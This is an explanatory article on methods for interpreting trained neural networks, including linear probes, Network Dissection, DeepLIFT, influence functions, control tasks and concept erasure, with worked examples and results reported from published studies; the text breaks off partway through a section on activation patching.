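# Linear probes, feature maps, DeepLIFT and influence functions: explaining deep networks after training

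## What is being explained, and the four questions the methods ask

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic by adjusting them over many examples. The finished network can perform very well even if its makers have little idea how it works. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain such networks in terms people can understand.

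Four methods from 2016 and 2017 explain deep networks in different ways. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to test what a simple classifier can read from one layer of a network. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues attached names such as "lamp" to single components of image networks. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), divides an output among the parts of the input. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang used a tool from statistics to trace a prediction back to training examples. Researchers apply all four methods after training, and none changes the network. Critics object that this is too late, because by then the network has mixed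 together the things an explanation would need to tell apart.

### A small image classifier

Alain and Bengio first tried their probes on a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28×28-pixel grayscale images. The network has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, the last of which outputs the classification.

A layer is one stage of the computation. It takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list. Each position in the output list is a unit, and the number there is the unit's activation for that input. In a fully connected layer, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a separate weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a non-linear step,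 a stack of these layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

A convolutional unit works on small patches of the image. Suppose the first layer has 32 units, each with a 5-by-5 grid of weights. A unit with positive weights along its middle row and negative weights above and below will have a high activation wherever a horizontal stroke crosses the patch. The same sum happens at every position in the image, so one unit produces a whole grid of activations, 28 by 28 with some padding at the edges. That grid is the unit's feature map. Thirty-two units give 32 feature maps, or 25,088 activations for one small picture, and the next layer takes all of them as its input. (Usage varies. Bau and colleagues call the grid an activation map, and many writers say "neuron" for "unit".)

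The last layer has ten units, one per digit, and a function called the softmax turns their ten sums into probabilities that add up to one. The loss on an example measures how far the network was from the right answer. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct digit. It is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. Training lowers the training loss, which is the average loss over all the training examples.

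Training uses gradients to lower the loss. A gradient is a list of derivatives, each giving the rate at which a result changes as one number changes. In training, the result is the loss and the numbers are the network's parameters, meaning its weights and constants. Each parameter is adjusted slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and this step is repeated thousands of times. Researchers can also take gradients of other results. The gradient of the "7" output with respect to the pixels shows which pixels would change that output most if they became slightly brighter. Influence functions also need second derivatives, which describe how the gradient for one parameter changes as another parameter changes. The full table of second derivatives of the training loss is called the Hessian, and it has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters.

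### Why working networks needed explaining

By 2016 the standard way to judge a classifier was by its accuracy on a test set, examples held back from training. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argued that people want interpretations when that score fails to capture what they care about in the real world. One of its examples is a model, first described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk.

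Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give an example where choosing by test accuracy would have meant picking the worse classifier. They compared two versions of a text classifier trained on newsgroup posts. The first was trained on the original posts, and the second on posts from which people had removed many of the features that would not carry over to other texts. The first version had higher accuracy on held-out posts from the same collection (94.0% to 88.6%) but lower accuracy on a separate dataset about religion (57.3% to 69.0%).

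The same researchers then deliberately built a bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow as a possible cue. After seeing explanations that highlighted the parts of each image behind the prediction, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The researchers report that the students also became much surer that the snow decided the predictions. The study was small and the flaw was planted, and because the students looked at the same pictures twice, a second look may account for some of the shift.

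Other motives had less to do with catching errors. European Union rules of the time offered people affected by automated decisions a "right to explanation". Koh and Liang mention this right and two other uses for explanations, improving models and discovering new science. Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT partly on simulated DNA sequences. A biologist studying DNA may care more about which letters drove a prediction than about the prediction itself.

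### Post-hoc explanation and built-in interpretability

A post-hoc method explains a network after training and leaves it unchanged. The alternative is to build a model whose own workings serve as the explanation, such as a small decision tree, where anyone can follow the branches from a patient's blood pressure to the prediction. Lipton saw a clear advantage in post-hoc methods because they let researchers interpret an opaque model "without sacrificing predictive performance". In their survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), Madsen, Reddy and Chandar point out that these methods are also useful when it is too late to build a different model, such as when one already in use has caused harm and a court wants to know why.

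A post-hoc explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful, that is, to correctly predict what happens when someone changes the network or its input. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record and never receives race as an input. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race, but that rule would be a false explanation of how the first model made them. Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions people should use models that are interpretable from the start.

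Rudin mainly criticizes explanations of this type, in which a second model imitates the first. None of the four methods quite fits that description. A linear probe is a second model, but it predicts labels that people supply rather than the network's outputs. The other three methods work from the network's activations or gradients. They can still mislead, but for reasons other than poor imitation.

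Claims that a network is interpretable by design also need checking, because designers often constrain only one part of the network and leave ordinary opaque layers around it. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps. One holds that only models designed to be explained can have faithful explanations, and the other that opaque models can have them too, though with difficulty. The paper finds few successes in either camp.

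### The four methods side by side

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort explanations by whether they attribute an output to parts of the input, to the training data or to the network's internal components. DeepLIFT belongs in the first group and influence functions in the second. Probes and Network Dissection examine internal components, but they fit the scheme less well because they compare activations with labels rather than measure contributions to the output.

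| Method | Question | What the researcher supplies besides the network | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Can a linear classifier predict this property from this layer's activations? | Examples with a label for the property | An error rate for each layer |
| Network Dissection | Which named concept does this unit respond to? | Images with concept labels, mostly pixel by pixel | A concept for the unit, with a score for how well the two overlap |
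| DeepLIFT | How much did each part of this input contribute to this output? | A neutral reference input to compare against | An attribution score for each part of the input |
| Influence functions | How would the loss on this test example change if one training example had more weight? | The training data, the loss function and the test example | An influence score for each training example |

Suppose the digit classifier labels a handwritten 7 as a 1. A researcher could fit a probe to each layer and check whether the activations of the second convolutional layer, for example, still separate 7s from 1s in general. The result would suggest whether the problem is likely to lie before or after that point. Network Dissection could show that some unit responds to horizontal bars, if someone had labeled the horizontal bars in a set of images. With DeepLIFT, the researcher would compare the image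 with an all-black one and get a score for how much each pixel contributed to the mistaken "1". Shrikumar and colleagues chose this reference for MNIST because its images have a black background. The researcher could use influence scores to find the training images that did most to raise or lower the loss on this 7, perhaps a few oddly drawn 1s.

The entries in the third column of the table also limit what a researcher can find. Probes and Network Dissection can only find properties that someone has already labelled. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching an understandable concept scores poorly in Network Dissection if the concept is missing from their image collection. DeepLIFT and influence functions need no concept labels, but they only assign numbers to pixels or training examples, and a person still has to work out what those pixels or examples have in common.

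### Feature maps and attribution maps

People loosely call two different pictures "feature maps". A feature map in the strict sense shows where in the image a hidden unit's activation is high. It has the resolution of the unit's layer, which deep in a network is often much coarser than the image. The map doesn't depend on which output a researcher is asking about. For a given image of a 7, the unit for horizontal strokes has the same feature map whether the question is about the "7" output or the "1" output.

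An attribution map gives each pixel of an input a score for one chosen output. The scores change when a different output is chosen. For example, the bar across the top of a 7 might count in favour of "7" and against "1". In the best-known kind, the saliency map, a pixel's score is the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. DeepLIFT also produces attribution maps, but it calculates the scores differently.

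Feature maps are easy to confuse with attribution maps because Zhang and colleagues, like much of the field, call input pixels and words "features", so people can easily shorten "feature attribution map" to "feature map". Some methods also compute attribution maps from feature maps. Grad-CAM, which Shrikumar and colleagues discuss as a forerunner, weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by the gradient of a chosen class's score with respect to that map, then combines the weighted maps into a coarse attribution map.

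### Entangled features

In discussions of a network's internals, "feature" also means a property of the input that the network represents, either in one unit or in a direction (a particular weighted combination of units). A concept is a property that people have named and labelled, such as "red". A network's features may not match human concepts, and "feature" is hard to define precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions and leaned towards a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit, though they admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

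A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a unit in a language model that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has units, in overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in a two-dimensional space.

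Features are entangled when they share units or directions, so that reading or changing one also involves another. Superposition makes entanglement unavoidable, but entanglement can also occur when a layer has enough units for all its features, as when two features are each spread across the same two units. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) treats entanglement as polysemanticity extended from a single unit to a whole layer.

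The simplest criticism of all four methods is that ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's features separate. A network can reach a low loss with its features thoroughly mixed, so a researcher who studies it after training can only describe the mixture, however tidy the labels and scores look. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, made a version of this point about methods closely related to linear probes, which assume that a network happens to gather the examples of each concept in one easily separated region. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay revised in March 2026, argues that attribution methods and probes both rely on an internal order that training never imposed, in models with "dense, entangled internal states". Both works propose constraining the network during training so that its features come out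 separate. Adebayo has a commercial interest in this remedy, as the head of Guide Labs, a company that builds language models meant to be interpretable.

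## Linear probes: measuring what can be read from each layer

The last layer of a classifier, which turns weighted sums of activations into probabilities, is a linear classifier. Alain and Bengio attached separate linear classifiers, called probes, to the earlier layers and measured how well each one predicted the labels. They compare the probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. A researcher can use the results to see how far into the network the classes become easy to tell apart.

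### Fitting a probe

The researcher freezes the network, so that its parameters no longer change, and runs labelled examples through it. For each example, layer *k* outputs a list of activations, *hₖ*. The probe for that layer is

softmax(*W hₖ* + *b*)

where *W* is a table of weights with one row per class, and *b* holds one constant per class. For a layer of 512 units and ten digits, that makes 5,130 numbers to fit. The researcher adjusts these numbers, and nothing else, to minimize the cross-entropy between the probe's probabilities and the correct labels. Every layer gets its own *W* and *b*.

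Alain and Bengio also fitted probes to networks that were still training. They blocked the gradients from the probe's loss at the point where the probe attaches, because those gradients would otherwise train the network to suit the probe. Once a network has finished training, it is faster to run every image through it once, save the activations to disk and fit the probes from the saved copies. With one large network, they could process about 100 images a second through the network itself, but 6,000 a second from the disk.

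Fitting *W* and *b* is a convex problem. Plotted against the probe's weights, the loss forms a surface like a bowl, with no separate dips where the fitting could get stuck above the true minimum. This lets us compare layers. If the probe on layer 6 ends with a lower loss than the probe on layer 5, the difference comes from the layers, not from how well the fitting happened to go. A probe with several layers of its own would lose this property, which is why Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use one.

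Convexity guarantees the best fit only on the examples used for fitting. A layer with hundreds of thousands of activations gives a probe enough parameters to memorize those examples, and a low loss on them would not show how well the probe classifies new images. For this reason, Alain and Bengio mostly compared layers by their error on held-out images, and in large networks they reduced the number of activations first.

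### A probe on two units

Suppose a layer has two units. The first unit's activation, *x*, is 1 if a picture contains a horizontal stroke and 0 if it doesn't. The second unit's activation, *y*, does the same for a vertical stroke. The probe has to predict whether the picture contains exactly one stroke. With only two classes, it can be written as a single score, *w₁x* + *w₂y* + *c*, where a positive score means "yes".

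No choice of weights lets the probe classify all four pictures correctly. The scores of the blank picture and the picture with both strokes add up to *w₁* + *w₂* + 2*c*, and so do the scores of the two single-stroke pictures. A correct probe would need the first total to be negative and the second positive. Setting *w₁*, *w₂* and *c* to zero gives the lowest cross-entropy, with a probability of 0.5 for each picture.

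Now let the next layer compute *p* = ReLU(*x* + *y*) and *q* = ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1). A probe on this layer with the score 10*p* − 20*q* − 5 gets all four pictures right:

| Picture | First layer (*x*, *y*) | Second layer (*p*, *q*) | Probe score on second layer | Exactly one stroke? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −5 | No |
| Horizontal stroke | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 5 | Yes |
| Vertical stroke | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 5 | Yes |
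| Both strokes | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | −5 | No |

A score of 5 corresponds to a probability of 0.993 for "yes", and −5 to 0.007.

The improvement depends on the ReLU. A linear layer alone could not have helped, because if it outputs *Ah* + *d*, a probe on that output computes *W*(*Ah* + *d*) + *b*, which is another linear probe on *h*.

### Less information, lower error

Alain and Bengio found that probes on deeper layers predicted the labels better, even though a deeper layer cannot contain more information about them. Each layer computes its output from the layer before it, so it can lose information about the picture or its label but never add any. By the data processing inequality, if *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then *I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*), where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one variable reveals about another.

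They answer that a probe measures how convenient the information is for a linear classifier, not how much there is. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a page of the hexadecimal code that stores it. The code holds more information, but only the photograph would let a person on the savannah recognize the lion in time to escape.

The stroke example works the same way. If the four pictures are equally likely, the first layer holds two bits of information about which picture it was given. The second layer holds only 1.5 bits, because the horizontal and vertical strokes now produce identical activations. Yet the best probe can only guess from the first layer and makes no mistakes from the second.

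*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) measures convenience by counting only the information that a chosen family of predictors can use. For linear predictors, the usable information about the stroke label rises from zero to one bit between the two layers. Computation can create usable information, as when someone decrypts an intercepted message. The original inequality still holds for mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that transforming data creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

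From one layer to the next, some information can also become easier for a linear probe to read while other information becomes harder. In *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, He and Su (2024) fitted a linear regression at each layer of many language models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), represented by its number in the model's vocabulary. The share of variance left unexplained shrank by a nearly constant factor from layer to layer, about 0.7% per layer in the early model GPT-1. Over the same layers, fits for the current token got worse. He and Su describe this as forgetting, though the information could also survive in a form that is harder to read linearly. The improvement for the next token partly reflects added information. Language models pass information between positions in a text, so the activations at one word can pick up information about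 earlier words in deeper layers.

### Results in image networks

In the small MNIST network, Alain and Bengio placed probes before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step (pooling shrinks a feature map by merging neighbouring values). Before training, when the weights were random, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% along the network, with the biggest drop at the first ReLU. This fits the algebra above, since random linear combinations of pixels can't help a linear probe, but thousands of them can once the ReLU sets their negative values to zero. After training, the error fell at every step except for a slight rise after the purely linear step of the first fully connected layer, just before its activation function.

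The untrained result shows that a low probe error does not prove that a network has learned something. The raw pixels and random mixing may each explain part of the low error. A researcher can check by fitting the same probes to the same network before training, and only the difference between the two errors is evidence of learning.

ResNet-50 is a much larger image classifier made of 16 blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. Alain and Bengio probed a copy already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Random guessing on ImageNet has an error of 0.999. The probe error on held-out images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block. It rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77, where the network shrinks its feature maps and doubles their number.

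| Part of ResNet-50 | Feature maps in each block's output | Probe error after the first block | Probe error after the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

To keep these probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each feature map into a single number. At the input, this reduced 150,528 pixel values to three numbers, one per colour channel. The error of 0.99 there is therefore a poor guide to how well a linear classifier could do with the whole picture. The growing number of feature maps may also explain part of the later improvement, because each map gives the probe one more input. It can't explain all of the improvement, since the error also falls within each row of the table, where the number of feature maps stays the same.

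Alain and Bengio used a different shortcut for Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier. They gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations (which they call "features") from its layer. That was about a quarter of the activations in the smallest layers, which had about 4,000, but only about a quarter of one percent in a layer with 426,320. They admit that this gives some layers an unfair advantage and say they found no simple, fair solution. But they consider most of the comparisons reasonable because 13 of the 17 probes drew on layers with more than 100,000 activations. After two weeks of training, the error again fell almost without interruption from the early layers to the late ones. However, the first few layers are the largest, so the sampling probably favoured the deeper layers and made the trend look steeper than it was.

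Probes can also reveal faults that don't show up in the training loss. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad network for MNIST, with 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each, which was too deep to train in the normal way. They then added a skip connection, a direct path that carried the input past the first half of the layers. The loss began to fall, but probes showed that training had bypassed the first half, which carried no useful signal even though its weights were not zero.

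Probe accuracy doesn't always improve steadily with depth. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) reports probes on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The probes reached most of the network's final accuracy by about the fifth layer in a 12-layer fully connected network, and by about the eighth in the image classifier VGG-19. The paper calls the remaining layers a tunnel. They compress the activations and discard detail that doesn't help separate the classes, but add little that a linear probe can use.

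### From class labels to other properties

Alain and Bengio pointed out that researchers could also fit probes to labels the network wasn't trained on, to test whether a given part of the network holds information about some factor of interest. A low error on held-out examples shows that it does, though the network may not use that information. The information may also be present when the error is high. In the stroke example, the best linear probe could only guess the label, even though the first layer determined it completely.

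The last layer is often not the best one to probe for labels that a network wasn't trained on. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted more than 144,000 probes to 15 vision models and nine language models. All were transformers, the design behind most current language models, which consists of a stack of similar blocks. In one experiment, they took a vision model trained on one large image collection and probed it for the labels of other collections. When the new images differed a lot from the training images, layers in the middle gave the best accuracy. After the researchers trained the model further on the new labels, accuracy rose all the way to the last layers. Alain and Bengio had probed only for classes that their networks were trained to output, which may explain why their errors fell so steadily.

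The same study also supports the point about linear steps. Inside each block, a linear step increases the number of activations, often fourfold, and a non-linear function follows. In the vision models, the activations after the non-linear function gave the best probe in 64.8% of cases, and those just before it in 0.4%. The number of activations can't explain this difference, because it is the same before and after the function.

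Language models are trained to predict the next token, and other properties of a text are often easiest to read well before the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the activations of every layer on 32 text tasks, including classification and clustering. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%. Odonnat and colleagues found that probes worked best 50% to 70% of the way through their language models, but the gains were smaller. Probing the output of a block 60% of the way through, instead of the last block, changed accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Probing a different step inside that block raised the gain to about 2.4 points on average.

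The best layer also depends on how the researcher combines the activations for many tokens into one list. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) compared 25 text models. When they averaged over all the tokens, the best layer was in the first third of the network in 61.1% of runs. When they read only a special summary token, it was late in the network in 66.8% of runs. So a finding that a model represents some property "at layer 12" depends partly on the probe.

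A language model can assign a higher probability to a sentence with a common grammatical mistake than to a correct sentence with an unusual meaning. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for a separate signal of grammaticality in the activations. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made a damaged copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. Then they fitted a linear probe to tell the originals from the copies, using the activations at the last token. The middle layers generally worked best. On sentences that people had judged for grammar, the probe distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical ones better than the model's probabilities did.

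The probe was trained only on English but also worked in other languages. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored a randomly chosen grammatical Swedish sentence higher than an ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% when sentences were scored by the model's probabilities. In Chinese the figures were 67% and 58%. Wang and colleagues also tested pairs of grammatical sentences in which one was less plausible than the other. The probe did worse than the model's probabilities on these pairs, which is good evidence that it wasn't just measuring how likely a sentence was.

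A probe can also be trained to predict what the model is about to do. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of six language models at the end of each question, before the model began answering, and labelled the question by whether the model then answered it correctly. Their probe is simpler than Alain and Bengio's. It subtracts the average activations for incorrectly answered questions from the average for correctly answered ones, which gives a direction, and scores a new question by how far its activations lie along that direction. As few as 160 trivia questions were enough to train a robust probe, and its accuracy levelled off around the middle layers.

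The probe also worked without refitting on questions about cities and birth years and on simple sums, where it beat both the models' stated confidence and classifiers that used only the text of the question. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, it stayed close to chance no matter how many trivia questions were used to fit it. Although the labels recorded whether the model would be right, the probe had detected something narrower, perhaps whether the model could recall an answer in a single step.

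## Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe can predict a property accurately even if the network doesn't use that property to produce its output. The probe may have learned the task from its own training examples, with little help from the network. The network may hold the information without using it. Or the probe may rely on something that tends to accompany the property, as the probe for correct answers probably did, since it worked on trivia but not on mathematical word problems.

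Several studies had exposed such problems by the time Belinkov reviewed the method in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Adebayo's company, Guide Labs, still cites as an objection that probes can find information the network doesn't use.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a task that the network could not have learned. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and probes that assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in a sentence. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can get these tags right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They define a probe's selectivity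 as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gains a tenth of a point on the real tags, but it memorizes meaningless tags almost as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. This is another reason to prefer linear probes, besides the convexity that Alain and Bengio wanted, although even the linear probe memorizes a good deal.

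Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe there can use it to guess the tag. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, whereas Alain and Bengio had compared them to thermometers.

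Later work questioned whether control accuracy measures only the probe's skill. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe got 71% of the random tags right from the first layer and 65% from the second, so control accuracy also depends on the layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a new kind of probe that scored 74% on random tags. By selectivity it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other evidence. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. The task gives "love" a single tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so it rewards pure memorization.

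*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a standard check. Researchers can also design the random labels around a shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation copied from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will let the model recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. The average improvement was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, measured in AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

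### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With 45 tags and nothing to go on, each tag costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. Alice sends a small first block at this price. She and Bob then fit identical probes to the tags sent so far, and she uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. They refit the probe on the larger set and carry on until Bob has every tag. The total length is

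*L* = *t* log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(*yⱼ* | *hⱼ*)

where *t* is the number of tags in the first block and *K* the number of possible tags. The sum runs over all the later tags, and *p*(*yⱼ* | *hⱼ*) is the probability that the latest probe gave to the correct tag *yⱼ* from the activations *hⱼ*.

If a simple rule connects the activations to the tags, the probe learns it after a few blocks, and the remaining tags take few bits to send. If the probe has to memorize the tags word by word, the code is long even when the final accuracy is high. Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, its accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the code was 96 kilobits long for the real tags and 515 for the random ones.

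The contrast was sharper on the layer below, which represents each word without its context. There the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the real tags had the shorter code, at 173 kilobits against 302. The code lengths were also stable across ten probe designs, so researchers have less need to search for the right probe size.

### Properties the network doesn't need

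A short code shows that a layer stores a property in a convenient form, but the network may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task designed to make a chosen property useless. The task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. From a large dataset, the researchers kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision.

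Ravichander and colleagues then probed the trained networks for tense, using sentences in both the past and the present. With one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, almost the same as the 82.9% for the same type of network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would have given 50%. Memorizing verbs can't explain the result, because they used different verbs to fit and to test the probe.

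Much of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large collections of text. When the networks started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, which is still above chance. Again, it made little difference whether the training pairs had varied in tense.

Ravichander and colleagues found a similar result with an artificial task. They trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" did not affect the answer, but a probe could tell well above chance whether a string contained one. The probe was less accurate on networks with fewer units. This suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps irrelevant details because training does not reward removing them.

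### A probe that reads a second feature

A probe may also rely on a correlated feature even when it has no need to. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for a layer that keeps its features perfectly separate. Suppose a layer has two units. The first, *g*, is positive if a text describes a woman and negative if it describes a man. The second, *m*, is positive for one profession and negative for another. The probe has to predict gender from six texts, three about women and three about men:

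| Text | *g* | *m* | Distance from boundary, probe using *g* | Distance from boundary, probe using *g* + *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, first profession | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Woman, first profession | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 3.54 |
| Woman, second profession | 4 | −1 | 4.00 | 2.12 |
| Man, second profession | −1 | −1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Man, second profession | −4 | −1 | 4.00 | 3.54 |
| Man, first profession | −4 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.12 |

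The first unit alone classifies every text correctly. A probe that adds the two units also does, and it has a wider margin because the two hardest texts lie further from its boundary. When a linear classifier can separate the examples, minimizing the cross-entropy for long enough leads to the probe with the widest margin. So the fitted probe gives half its weight to profession, although gender alone would be enough. Kumar and colleagues show that this happens whenever the second feature helps with the examples nearest the boundary, even if it is useless for the others.

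### Erasing a property

Another way to test whether a network uses a property is to remove that property and see whether the network performs worse. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They fitted a linear probe for a property and deleted the directions it relied on from the activations. They repeated this with a new probe each time until the probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited activations to the part of BERT that predicts words.

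As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

A linear probe predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Yet erasing this property did not harm BERT's predictions. Erasing the labels of named entities, such as people and places, lowered BERT's accuracy by 11 points. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, but six properties are too few to settle whether the two are related.

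The largest effects were the least trustworthy. To remove the labels for grammatical relations between words, the procedure deleted 738 directions from a 768-unit layer. Accuracy fell to 7%, but deleting random directions on the same scale also lowered it to 12%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with gentler methods. One of these, mean projection, deletes one direction per label, found by comparing the average activations for that label with the average for all the others.

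The other method, from *LEACE* (2023), makes the smallest linear edit to the activations that prevents linear classifiers from using them to predict the property, with size measured by average squared change (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). The table gives BERT's accuracy after each deletion.

| Property erased | Repeated probing, original study | Random directions, original study | Mean projection | LEACE |
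|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 7% | 12% | 79% | 87% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 12% | 56% | 65% | 71% |
| Broad parts of speech | 62% | 90% | 87% | 90% |

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues deleted random directions on the smaller scale of the gentler methods, accuracy stayed at about 94%. BERT therefore seems to use all three properties, but much less than the original figures implied. When they reran the original method, it failed its control in two of the three cases, because random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion.

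Correlated features remain a problem even with gentler erasure. In the example with two units, suppose the network predicts profession from *m* alone. Deleting the probe's direction changes *m* to (*m* − *g*)/2. For the woman with *g* = 4 and *m* = 1, the new value is −1.5, and the network predicts the wrong profession. A researcher seeing this drop in accuracy would conclude that the network had used gender, but it had ignored gender until the deletion mixed *g* into *m*. LEACE would alter *m* too, because it has to remove all linear information about gender, and profession is correlated with gender in these texts.

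Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, checked for such side effects with separate probes. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They edited BERT's activations to switch or erase the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural), then used the probes to test whether the subject's number had changed and whether the other noun's had stayed the same. No editing method achieved both well at every layer. Methods that switched the subject's number were far more reliable than methods that erased it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same checks to the newer Llama-3-8B.

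### Copying and adding activations

Researchers can also copy activations from one run of a network into another, a technique called activation patching. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applies it to a vision transformer that counts black shapes in an image. The network divides the image into patches, passes information between them, and gives its answer from a separate summary token.

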